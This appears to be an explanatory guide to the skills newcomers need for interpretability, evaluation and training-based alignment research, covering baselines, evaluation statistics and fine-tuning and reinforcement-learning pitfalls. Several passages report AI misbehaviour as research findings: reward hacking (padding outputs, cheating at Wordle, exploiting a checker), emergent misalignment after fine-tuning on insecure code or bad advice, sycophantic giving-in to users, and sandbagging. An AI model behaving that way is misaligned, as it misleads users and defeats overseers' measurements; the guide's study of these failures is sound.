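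General knowledge would have helped here. Nanda and Smith want beginners to understand that a vector space has no natural set of axes, which is why the coordinate-by-coordinate maximum looks suspicious. Anyone who has coded attention would also recognise the better baseline. The researchers who used the weaker one surely knew both things, but people don't always think of what they know while designing a comparison.

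At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Plain linear probes did better, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that they were really simple and really boring. He and Rajamanoharan worked on both this project and the one with 113 data sets, so the two results aren't fully independent.

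AxBench, from a separate group mostly at Stanford, tested steering as well as detection. On its scale from 0 to 2, prompting the model to include a concept scored 0.894 on average. Fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.615, difference-in-means vectors (the method used in the happiness exercise) scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. A beginner whose happiness vector works has reproduced a method that does far worse than prompting, at least on models trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 Small has had no such training, so a fair comparison there would be to start the text with a cheerful sentence.

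The negative results may understate how well sparse autoencoders can steer models. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had relied on poor descriptions of what each feature does. They labelled features by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, then steered with the best matches. On several of the forums, sparse autoencoders scored about as high as LoRA had on AxBench, though still lower than prompting.

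But the LoRA score came from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had rerun it. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Better labels probably account for part of the improvement, but it's hard to say how much without a LoRA score on the new labels.

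Coursework alone does not prevent missing baselines. The people who made these comparisons knew far more machine learning than any newcomer will learn in a year. Nanda, who has written a good deal about scepticism, says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. Somebody exposed the errors in a second round of work by putting as much effort into the boring method as into the interesting one. A newcomer can practise this from the first mini-project, and it takes more time than knowledge.

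### What to learn first and what to leave

Judging by the steps of the two exercises, a newcomer needs the following on the first day:

- enough Python to run a model and check the shape of every tensor;
- vectors, averages and dot products;
- an outline of the transformer, in which each token has a vector, blocks add to it, and information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones;
- held-out data, a control and at least one simple baseline.

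Someone who already programs can probably learn this in days rather than months. The last item deserves more of that time than it usually gets, because mistakes in the other three are often easy to notice.

Backpropagation and optimisers can wait, because the happiness vector involves no training and a library trains the probe. Newcomers need them once they want to learn a steering vector by gradient descent or train a sparse autoencoder. Writing a transformer from scratch, which Nanda lists as essential, can also wait a week or two. It matters more once a project involves copying activations between particular parts of a model, because a vague understanding of those parts leads to experiments that run but produce meaningless results. Nanda and Smith treat singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a matrix into simpler pieces, as a bonus.

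Interpretability projects on language models seldom use convolutional networks, image generation or the details of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A project on a vision model, or on how a model plays a game, would be an exception. Classical machine learning is more useful because it often supplies baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared their probes with logistic regression, small neural networks, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and regression on principal components. A newcomer needs to know roughly what each of these methods does and how to run it from a library, but not how to derive it.

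## Which gaps hinder newcomers to evaluations?

Many evaluations never require backpropagation, because somebody else has already trained the model, while people starting an interpretability project can put off learning it for a few weeks. The evaluator's program sends the model text, stores the replies and scores them. The evaluator needs enough software engineering to run hundreds of requests and notice when some fail, enough experimental design to know what a score means, and enough statistics to know how far to trust it.

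Evaluation work also takes practical knowledge of how prompts, sampling settings and tools change a model's behaviour, which a general machine-learning course is unlikely to teach. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) calls this "LLM steering" and treats it as an evaluation engineer's core skill. Apollo's evaluators learned much of it by playing around with models and often found it hard to write down or pass on.

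### Does the model give in to the user?

Suppose a newcomer wants to test whether a model gives in when a user confidently states something false. She plans 100 multiple-choice questions, each with the user first asserting a wrong option, and will score the model by the share it answers correctly.

Her first job is to define the behaviour, and the plan has a flaw here. "Giving in" should mean abandoning an answer the model would otherwise have given. Suppose Model A can answer 80 of the 100 questions when nobody suggests an answer, and gives in on 10 of those. Model B can answer 95 and gives in on 19. If both accept the user's claim whenever they don't know the answer, A scores 70 per cent and B scores 76. B looks more resistant, although it gave in on 20 per cent of the questions it could answer and A on only 12.5 per cent.

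The fix is to ask every question once without the user's claim. More generally, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends separately testing any knowledge that a test relies on but isn't meant to measure, then adjusting the scores.

She also has to decide whether she wants to know if the behaviour ever occurs, which Apollo calls red-teaming, or how often it occurs, which Apollo calls benchmarking. One transcript can show that the behaviour occurs, but it is almost no evidence of how often. For benchmarking, Apollo advises interacting with the model as little as possible while designing the test. If she drafts 300 questions, tries them on Model A and keeps the 100 that most often produce the behaviour, Model B will tend to look better even if the two models are equally resistant.

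Next she writes the questions. The easiest source is an existing quiz, but its questions may be unusual in ways that matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so it uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score wouldn't predict how a model copes with larger numbers. She should also shuffle the options, because if the user's wrong answer is always option A, a model that simply favours A will seem to give in.

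Both models need the same wording and tools, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in setup. Many beginners would also set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero so that the results repeat exactly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the score itself. If a model resists the user 60 per cent of the time on a question with a single-token answer, it will always resist at temperature zero. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between a third and 1, setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67 to 75 per cent.

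Asking each question several times and averaging is safer. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions she happened to write. Ten answers to each of 100 questions therefore give a less precise score than one answer to each of 1,000.

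Her script then grades the replies, and ordinary programming errors in it can look like findings. A script that takes the first capital letter between A and D as the model's choice will record A for the reply "A common mistake is to pick C, but the answer is B". If six of Model A's requests time out and the script counts an empty reply as giving in, the bug alone produces a six-point gap. Reading 30 or 40 full transcripts, including some that the script marked as correct, should catch most errors this large.

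### Could a six-point gap be chance?

Suppose she has fixed all this and now uses only questions that both models can answer when nobody interferes. Model A resists the user on 70 of 100 questions, and Model B on 76 of a different 100. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}+\frac{0.76\times0.24}{100}}\approx 0.063,$$

or 6.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +18 points. If the models were equally resistant, a gap of at least six points in one direction or the other would turn up about a third of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size, she would need about 860 questions for each model.

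She can do better by giving both models the same questions. Suppose both resist the user on 68 of them and both give in on 22. On two questions only A resists, and on eight only B does. The scores are still 70 and 76, but the models differ on just 10 per cent of the questions, and the standard error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.06^2}{100}}\approx 0.031.$$

The paired calculation halves the standard error for no extra work. The gain depends on the two models tending to get the same questions wrong. If they had differed on 30 questions, with B right on 18 and A on 12, the standard error would be 5.4 points, hardly lower than without pairing. Miller recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practicable. It needs the result for every question, so a newcomer who saves only the totals can't do it later.

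The gap is now 1.9 standard errors, which looks close to significant, but it depends on only ten questions and the formula assumes a large sample. If the models were equally resistant, each of those ten would be like a coin toss, and a split of 8 to 2 or worse would happen 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent under the large-sample formula. She should report that B may be somewhat more resistant, but that 100 questions are too few to be sure.

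Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the large-sample formulas that Miller recommends, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies when there are many independent questions. They simulated small evaluations with known true scores and checked how often the formulas' 95 per cent intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, the intervals did so 92.5 per cent of the time. They call the overall pattern "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points, though smaller samples did worse.

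Their objection matters much more when a score is close to 0 or 100 per cent, as it often is in tests for rare, dangerous behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 trials, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that it never misbehaves. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent. A model at the top of that range would misbehave about 37,000 times in a million conversations. Calculating the interval takes one line of code with a standard Python library.

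### When questions come in groups

A newcomer who needs 100 questions quickly might write ten and have a language model produce ten variants of each. All the formulas above assume independent questions, but these aren't, because a model that resists the user on one variant will probably resist on the others.

The standard correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any other questions) to 1 (identical). Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for variants of school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers. With ten variants per question, the multiplier is about 2.8. The 100 questions are then worth about 13 independent ones, and if each model gets its own groups, the standard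 error of 6.3 points becomes about 17.

Qiu also measured the effect directly by drawing many sets of 100 problems and scoring a small mathematics model on each set. With 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points; with ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2. The usual 95 per cent intervals were no wider for the second design, so under that design they contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

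Grouping isn't always this harmful. Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Miller found that, on reading tests with several questions per passage, correcting for grouping tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10 per cent on another. Nobody knows in advance how much grouping will matter on a new test, but earlier models' results on the same questions give a good idea.

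Correcting for groups afterwards works poorly when there are few of them. When Qiu resampled whole templates instead of single questions, the intervals from ten templates contained the true score only 85 per cent of the time. When all the programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it. So the newcomer should write questions from many sources, even if that means fewer questions. Ignoring groups is probably the most harmful of these statistical mistakes for a beginner, because it can make an interval several times too narrow without anything in the results looking wrong.

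### Published benchmarks have the same weaknesses

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that the other 84 per cent aren't necessarily reporting noise. Some gaps between models are too large to need a test.

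About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it claimed to. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The 16 per cent figure for statistical tests is probably among the more reliable ones, because it is easier to judge whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether a definition is contested.

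Most of the people who built these benchmarks were not beginners, and they published at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Their omissions therefore suggest that knowing machine learning doesn't prevent these mistakes, but don't show how often newcomers make them.

Psychologists have long had ways to check whether a test measures the right thing, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of them to language models. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). To check her test of giving in, the newcomer could run ten models on it, on someone else's test of the same tendency, and on a general-knowledge quiz. If her test's ranking of the models is closer to the quiz's than to the other test's,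 she has probably measured knowledge. Repeating her test wouldn't reveal this, because a test can give the same scores every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### What evaluation organisations ask for

Job adverts are useful evidence of the gaps that hinder newcomers, because the employers run evaluations every day and have to choose which skills to mention. However, adverts show what employers want, which isn't the same as what beginners get wrong.

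METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Its 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists software engineering, speed and close attention to detail as required skills, including the ability to "spot bugs in transcripts". Understanding of research is a bonus, and neither the required nor the optional skills include training models. Apollo Research's 2026 advertisement for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* lists strong Python, data analysis, clear writing and fluent use of AI models, and it doesn't require experience training models either.

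The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert for its societal-impacts team is more explicit about machine learning. Candidates need to know enough of it to understand recent papers, and they need experience in machine-learning engineering, data engineering or web development.

Employers put more weight on judgement for research roles. In *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR looks for people who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations", and it chooses candidates mainly by giving them sample work. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) requires candidates to have designed and run experiments and to be able to test alternative explanations for a result. Apollo welcomes self-taught applicants and suggests preparing for its interviews by building evaluations, for example of language-model agents in Inspect.

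Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also strongly recommends that beginners start with a hands-on project rather than study general skills first. Apollo suggests learning general skills first mainly for people who are very new to software or machine-learning engineering. For the project, it suggests picking a quantity, finding a crude way to measure it, making the measurement more rigorous, looking for its weaknesses and repeating. But repeating this cycle on the same questions and models gradually fits the test to those models, so a newcomer should write new questions for the final run.

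Reading also has some value. Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* says that tinkering can take people a long way, but that papers saved the team "many months of research effort".

There is little evidence from newcomers about what went wrong in their first evaluations. The closest comes from ARENA participants who asked for more guidance on baselines and statistical significance. Their gaps were in experimental design and statistics.

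### When an evaluator needs more machine learning

The table sorts some typical failures by the knowledge that would have prevented them. The sorting is inferred from the steps involved, not from a count of real cases.

| What went wrong | False conclusion | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The script scored timed-out requests as failures | One model is worse | Software: reading transcripts |
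| The model never knew the answer | It gives in to users | Task design: asking without the user's claim |
| Ten variants each of ten questions counted as 100 | The gap is real | Statistics: correcting for groups |
| No misbehaviour in 100 trials, reported without an interval | The model never misbehaves | Statistics: a Wilson interval |
| Wrong chat template on a model run locally | The model is less capable | Machine learning: how chat models format text |
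| Fine-tuning with a step size that was far too small | The model can't do the task | Machine learning: how training works |

Fine-tuning matters when an evaluator wants to claim that a model can't do something. One success shows that it can, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt, left out a tool, or tested a model trained to refuse. Apollo points out that a malicious user would probably fine-tune a model rather than just prompt it, so evaluators should do the same in a controlled setting. For agents, Apollo suggests reinforcement learning.

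A gap in machine learning can do the most damage when an evaluation involves fine-tuning a model to bring out a dangerous ability. If the step size is far too small, the fine-tuned model will be almost identical to the original and get the same low score. The code runs without errors, and the newcomer reports that even training couldn't bring out the ability. One safeguard is to run the same training code on something the model is sure to learn, such as ending every reply with a particular word. If that fails too, the fault is in the training. Someone who has never trained a model may not think of this check, and to fix the fault they would need some of the practical knowledge that training-based alignment requires.

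Some evaluations also require knowledge of machine learning because it is the subject of the test. In 2025, METR advertised for people to build tests of whether models can do AI research. It wanted candidates with a strong publication record in machine learning or several years of solving hard problems in the field. Such tests need someone who can judge whether the model's research is good. The AI Security Institute's model-transparency team studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. For its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency* role, the institute asks for expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience of frontier language-model research. A newcomer interested in either kind of work has good reason to study more machine learning first, or to start with a simpler evaluation and learn along the way.

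## Which gaps hinder newcomers to training-based alignment?

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model with far too low a learning rate may report that the model lacks an ability it could easily have learned. Every project in training-based alignment carries this kind of risk, because the newcomer trains the model as well as testing it, and a training mistake can look like a finding about alignment. This is the main reason training-based alignment requires more knowledge of general machine learning than interpretability or evaluations do.

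Feedback is also slow. Someone who mixes up the labels for a probe can fix them and refit the probe within a minute. But comparing two sets of training data at four learning rates (the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent), with three random seeds for each, takes 24 training runs. That takes a day of computing at an hour per run, or eight days at eight hours per run.

Settings interact, too. In LoRA, a layer turns its input $x$ into

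$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where $r$ is the width of the two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that the programmer picks. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* warns that the best learning rate shifts whenever the thin matrices change size. In a study of models trained on bad financial advice, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used $\alpha = 256$ with $r = 1$ in one setup and $\alpha = 64$ with $r = 32$ in another, so the multiplier $\alpha/r$ was 256 in one and 2 in the other. A newcomer who copies only the learning rate from a paper like this hasn't copied the setup.

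The training loss measures how well the model predicts the training text, which may not be what the researcher cares about, but beginners naturally treat it as a measure of progress. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a lower training loss went with more misbehaviour on unrelated questions, so someone trying to give a model one narrow fault would have seen the loss improve as the fault spread.

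### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with the answers it should produce. The project that trains a small model on bad financial advice is an example.

Newcomers can go wrong as early as formatting the training data. The code has to wrap each question and answer in the model's chat template, put an end marker after the answer, and compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. It can get any of these wrong without crashing. For example, if the end marker is missing, the model may learn the advice in the answers but not when to stop, and a language model grading its replies may score the rambling as misaligned.

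Counting the wrong tokens is harder to notice. If each example has 90 tokens of question and 10 of answer, and the code counts all 100, the questions get 90 per cent of the weight in the loss. Suppose the loss on the questions falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while the loss on the answers stays at 1.0. The total falls from 2.8 to 1.9 and the loss curve looks normal, but the model has only got better at predicting what users ask. In *Lecture 4* of his post-training course, Lambert lists such masking errors among the silent mistakes he considers the hardest bugs in reinforcement learning. They are just as easy to make in supervised fine-tuning. Printing one finished example, with a mark beside every token counted in the loss, should expose all three errors in a few minutes.

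Choosing a learning rate is the best-measured problem. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that LoRA's average accuracy on a set of tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model, was 66.2 per cent at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, 77.6 per cent near $2\times10^{-4}$ and 61.1 per cent at $5\times10^{-4}$. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), researchers trained a different kind of model to recognise unsafe prompts. LoRA did best there at $5\times10^{-5}$, and the rate they had chosen in advance, $2\times10^{-4}$, scored 3.4 points lower. The best rate in each project was a poor choice in the other, so newcomers can't safely copy one from a blog post.

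Full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, lost only 0.2 points in the second project when its learning rate was left untuned. Newcomers usually choose LoRA because it's cheap, but in that project at least, LoRA was more sensitive to an untuned rate. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* describes another common error: keeping the learning rate from full fine-tuning when switching to LoRA. LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times higher.

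In the bad-advice project, a learning rate that is too low could lead the newcomer to conclude that bad advice doesn't spread, when training has barely changed the model. They can rule this out by first asking the model new questions about money. If it still gives good financial advice, the experiment hasn't yet tested whether bad advice spreads.

Published researchers skip this tuning too. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 papers on LoRA and its proposed improvements, 46 of which reported results at a single fixed learning rate. One improvement had a claimed gain of around 10 per cent on a mathematics test. But when Lee and colleagues properly tuned plain LoRA and nine of the improved versions, all ten reached peak scores within 1 to 2 per cent of each other.

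### When to stop training, and what to compare with

The length of training can change the conclusion too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on code with hidden security flaws. They trained a control version of each model on secure code, held back 600 examples for validation, and saved copies of the open models during training. Only two of the 12 open models became broadly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one.

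DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of them, shows why the saved copies matter. With one seed, it had learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40 with no detectable misalignment elsewhere, but by the end it was clearly misaligned. A newcomer who stopped at step 8 and one who tested only the final model would reach opposite conclusions about whether training on insecure code makes this model dangerous.

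Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping training early avoids the problem in most cases. Their evidence is a little weaker than that, because they looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control, and a small but real difference may not be statistically significant. They also used only two seeds per model. Still, their results are a good reason to test several checkpoints instead of one.

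This isn't quite overfitting, because testing the model on held-out code would reveal overfitting but not misbehaviour on other subjects. The bad-advice project therefore needs both held-out questions about money and unrelated questions. It also needs a short test of general ability, because a damaged model may give strange answers that have little to do with alignment.

A fine-tuning experiment also needs a control model trained on harmless data, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model behave worse. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 2 per cent of unrelated questions before training, 20 per cent after training on bad advice, and 5 per cent after training on good advice. The content of the bad advice would then account for about 15 of the 18 percentage points of increase.

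*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has the largest set of such controls here, with 104 models fine-tuned on data that matched the harmful data in prompts, subject and format. Their average shift towards misalignment was −0.023 on the benchmark's scale, which is almost nothing. But one Ministral model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Most controls will probably show little shift, but a newcomer can't know beforehand whether theirs will be an exception.

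Controls also have to match in ways that are easy to overlook. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the quick realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one base model, but a difference in length is a risk whenever the two sets of answers come from different prompts or models.

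Before trusting a result from a fine-tuned model, a newcomer should have:

- printed a formatted example and checked which tokens count towards the loss;
- shuffled the data and kept near-duplicates of the training examples out of the held-out set;
- tried about four learning rates, such as $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, and chosen one on validation data;
- confirmed that the model learned the intended behaviour on new questions in the same subject;
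- tested several checkpoints on unrelated questions and on general ability;
- trained a control on harmless answers with the same questions, format and typical length;
- repeated the main comparison with other random seeds;
- read a few dozen replies in full.

A mainstream deep-learning course covers learning rates, validation and overfitting well. It is less likely to cover chat templates or matched controls, which newcomers will probably have to learn from research papers and their own mistakes.

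### When every answer gets the same reward

Participants in ARENA's eighth run rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning on arrival than in any other subject. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's own answers, and nobody supplies the answer the model should give.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for language models, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

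$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $A$ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the only correct one gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38.

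If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Real code adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then gives no learning signal, even though the reward function did its job perfectly. The same happens when all eight are right. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group contains no success is

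$$(1-p)^8.$$

At a success rate of 1 per cent, the probability that all eight answers in a group are wrong is $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$, so the model learns nothing from about 92 per cent of groups. At 20 per cent, the probability falls to $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. With 16 questions per training step and a success rate of 1 per cent, all 128 answers will be wrong in about 28 per cent of steps.

An average success rate can also understate the problem. An average of 1 per cent could mean that the model solves 5 per cent of the questions a fifth of the time and never solves the rest. In that case, about 96 per cent of groups are useless.

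A newcomer who has only done supervised fine-tuning could easily mistake a flat reward curve for a bug. Suppose he starts a run on hard problems and the average reward stays near 0.01 for 200 steps. In his experience, a curve that flat means the weights aren't updating, so he rewrites the reward function, changes the optimiser and raises the learning rate tenfold. The original code was correct, but his changes may have introduced a bug, and the higher learning rate can make the updates from the few useful groups of samples too large.

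A newcomer can't tell from the loss whether a group of answers is useful for training. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so in the simplest version of GRPO, with one update per batch and no extra penalty, the loss is zero for every group. Only the gradient shows the difference, because it is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure as invisible in ordinary loss and accuracy curves. It reports that 28 to 45 per cent of groups had equal rewards in its own runs on mathematics problems.

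Across 245 training runs, that share early in training accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. Part of this relationship must come from the design, because the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, and small models would do badly on hard problems anyway. But calculating the share takes almost no computation, so a newcomer should plot it from the first run.

Two other checks help tell a sparse reward from a coding fault. One is to run the same code on easier questions that the model already answers correctly 20 to 50 per cent of the time. If the reward climbs, the training code probably works and the original questions were too hard. The other is to read some answers next to their rewards, because a faulty answer checker can make a reward look sparse, for example by rejecting "1/2" when the answer key has "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,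 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

Once the newcomer has confirmed that the reward is sparse, they can choose easier questions or do some supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model succeeds more often. Generating 64 answers per question instead of eight would also help, but it would take eight times as much compute, and at a success rate of 1 per cent, about 53 per cent of groups would still contain no success.

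More signal doesn't always fix a flat curve. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning runs that researchers suspected had plateaued simply because they had too little usable signal. Increasing it substantially left performance on the same plateau. A newcomer who has just learned about empty groups could make the opposite mistake and blame them for every flat curve.

### What goes wrong in first reinforcement-learning projects

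Newcomers have published few detailed accounts of training-based alignment projects. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes one of its writer's first experiments with the method, training a small model to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was not sparse, since it fell with each character above or below 20. But the model began to fill its whole allowance of 256 tokens with random numbers. All eight answers to each prompt then had the same length and reward, and learning stopped before the model had seen 1 per cent of the data. Looking for a bug in the code would have wasted time, because it came almost unchanged from a library's introductory example. The useful clue was a plot showing that the standard deviation of the rewards had gone flat.

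Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the researcher wanted. *9 Lessons I Learned While Doing RL Post-Training for LLMs* describes a model that was rewarded only for putting its code in the right format, and the code often failed to run. In *leanings from my first RL training run or maybe runs* (2026), a newcomer who had decided to stop studying theory trained a small model to play Wordle, and it learned to cheat and then collapsed. Baroni and Baker (2025), in *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, say their project fell short because of reward hacking, sparse rewards, and a five-day limit, and because it was their first major exposure to reinforcement learning.

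These people noticed that something had gone wrong, so their accounts can't show how often newcomers miss such problems. *9 Lessons* and the summary-writing newcomer's account both describe recognising a problem partly by looking at the model's answers. Doing that requires no theory, though some theory helps to explain what the answers show.

It also helps to know which errors in a reward matter most. If a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, and the errors are random, the average learning signal shrinks by a factor

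$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Flipping 40 per cent of rewards leaves $J = 0.2$, a fifth of the original signal. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, so not every model tolerates this much error.

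Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far worse than random ones. In one experiment in the review, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the model ended with an accuracy of 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6 per cent. A newcomer might reasonably accept a checker that makes occasional random mistakes, but should spend an hour trying to cheat the checker before training starts.

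### Random rewards that raised scores

A useless reward can also appear to work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark. It scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| What earned a reward | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
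| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| An answer in the requested box, right or wrong | +13.8 points |

If a fair coin decides each reward, all eight answers in a group get the same reward less than 1 per cent of the time, so this run would easily pass the check for empty groups. A newcomer could have tested a new reward idea on this model, gained 20 points, and credited the idea. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards mostly had no effect or lowered the scores.

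Researchers still disagree about the cause. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about an answer, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. This may reinforce what the model already tends to do. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked through problems in Python, without running the code, in 65 per cent of its answers. Random or wrong rewards raised that share to over 90 per cent.

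Answers that used Python were right 60.9 per cent of the time before training, against 28.0 per cent for the rest. If those accuracy rates stayed the same, raising the share of Python answers from 65 to 90 per cent would add about 8 points, and raising it to 100 per cent would add 11.5. The coin-toss training added 21.4 points, so using Python more often can't explain the whole gain. The training must also have made at least one of the two types of answer more accurate.

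Contamination may explain some of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Adding the official chat template also lowered its starting score sharply, so much of the apparent learning was recovery from an unfamiliar format. On newer problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, weak and false rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, although those problems are also harder.

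*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation, that clipping makes the model's answers less varied without teaching it anything. It used training data that its researchers considered uncontaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more weight to the starting model and the prompt. When its researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the results depended heavily on whether they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

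A newcomer can avoid being fooled without settling this question. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using meaningless rewards as controls and testing on several families of models. The original model's score also needs careful measurement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a much lower score for the original model than official or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested correctly. As with probe baselines, a longer course would probably not have been enough to prevent these errors.

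### A mistaken belief about fine-tuning

Some gaps are conceptual. One researcher finished MATS believing that the danger in language models came from reinforcement learning. The researcher thought a model with a little fine-tuning would still be close to a harmless imitator of text, so people could safely turn it into a superhuman research assistant, and said so in a talk to people learning about alignment.

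They now think this was wrong. They argue that a system able to do original research must choose actions for their consequences, however its developers trained it, so the amount of reinforcement learning is a poor guide to the danger. They blame the mistake on ideas that were fashionable at the time and on reading too much into the best current technique.

More coursework probably wouldn't have prevented it. Courses explain how fine-tuning changes a model, but not what a much more capable future system would have to be like. Other researchers also dispute the revised view, so there was no agreed answer to teach. Arguing with people who disagreed might have helped more. One testable part of the old belief is that a small amount of fine-tuning changes behaviour only slightly. The later experiments on insecure code count against this, since 40 steps were enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 broadly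 misaligned.

### What to learn before a first project

Nobody has compared newcomers who prepared differently, so these recommendations are inferred from the steps of the work and the failures above. Before a first fine-tuning project, a newcomer should understand gradient descent, the loss on each token, learning rates, overfitting, and how data is split into training, validation and test sets. They should know roughly how a transformer works and be able to explain every line of a short training loop, but they needn't derive backpropagation by hand. They should also have fine-tuned a small model on a trivial task and confirmed that it worked. A programmer who knows basic statistics could probably do all this in a week or two.

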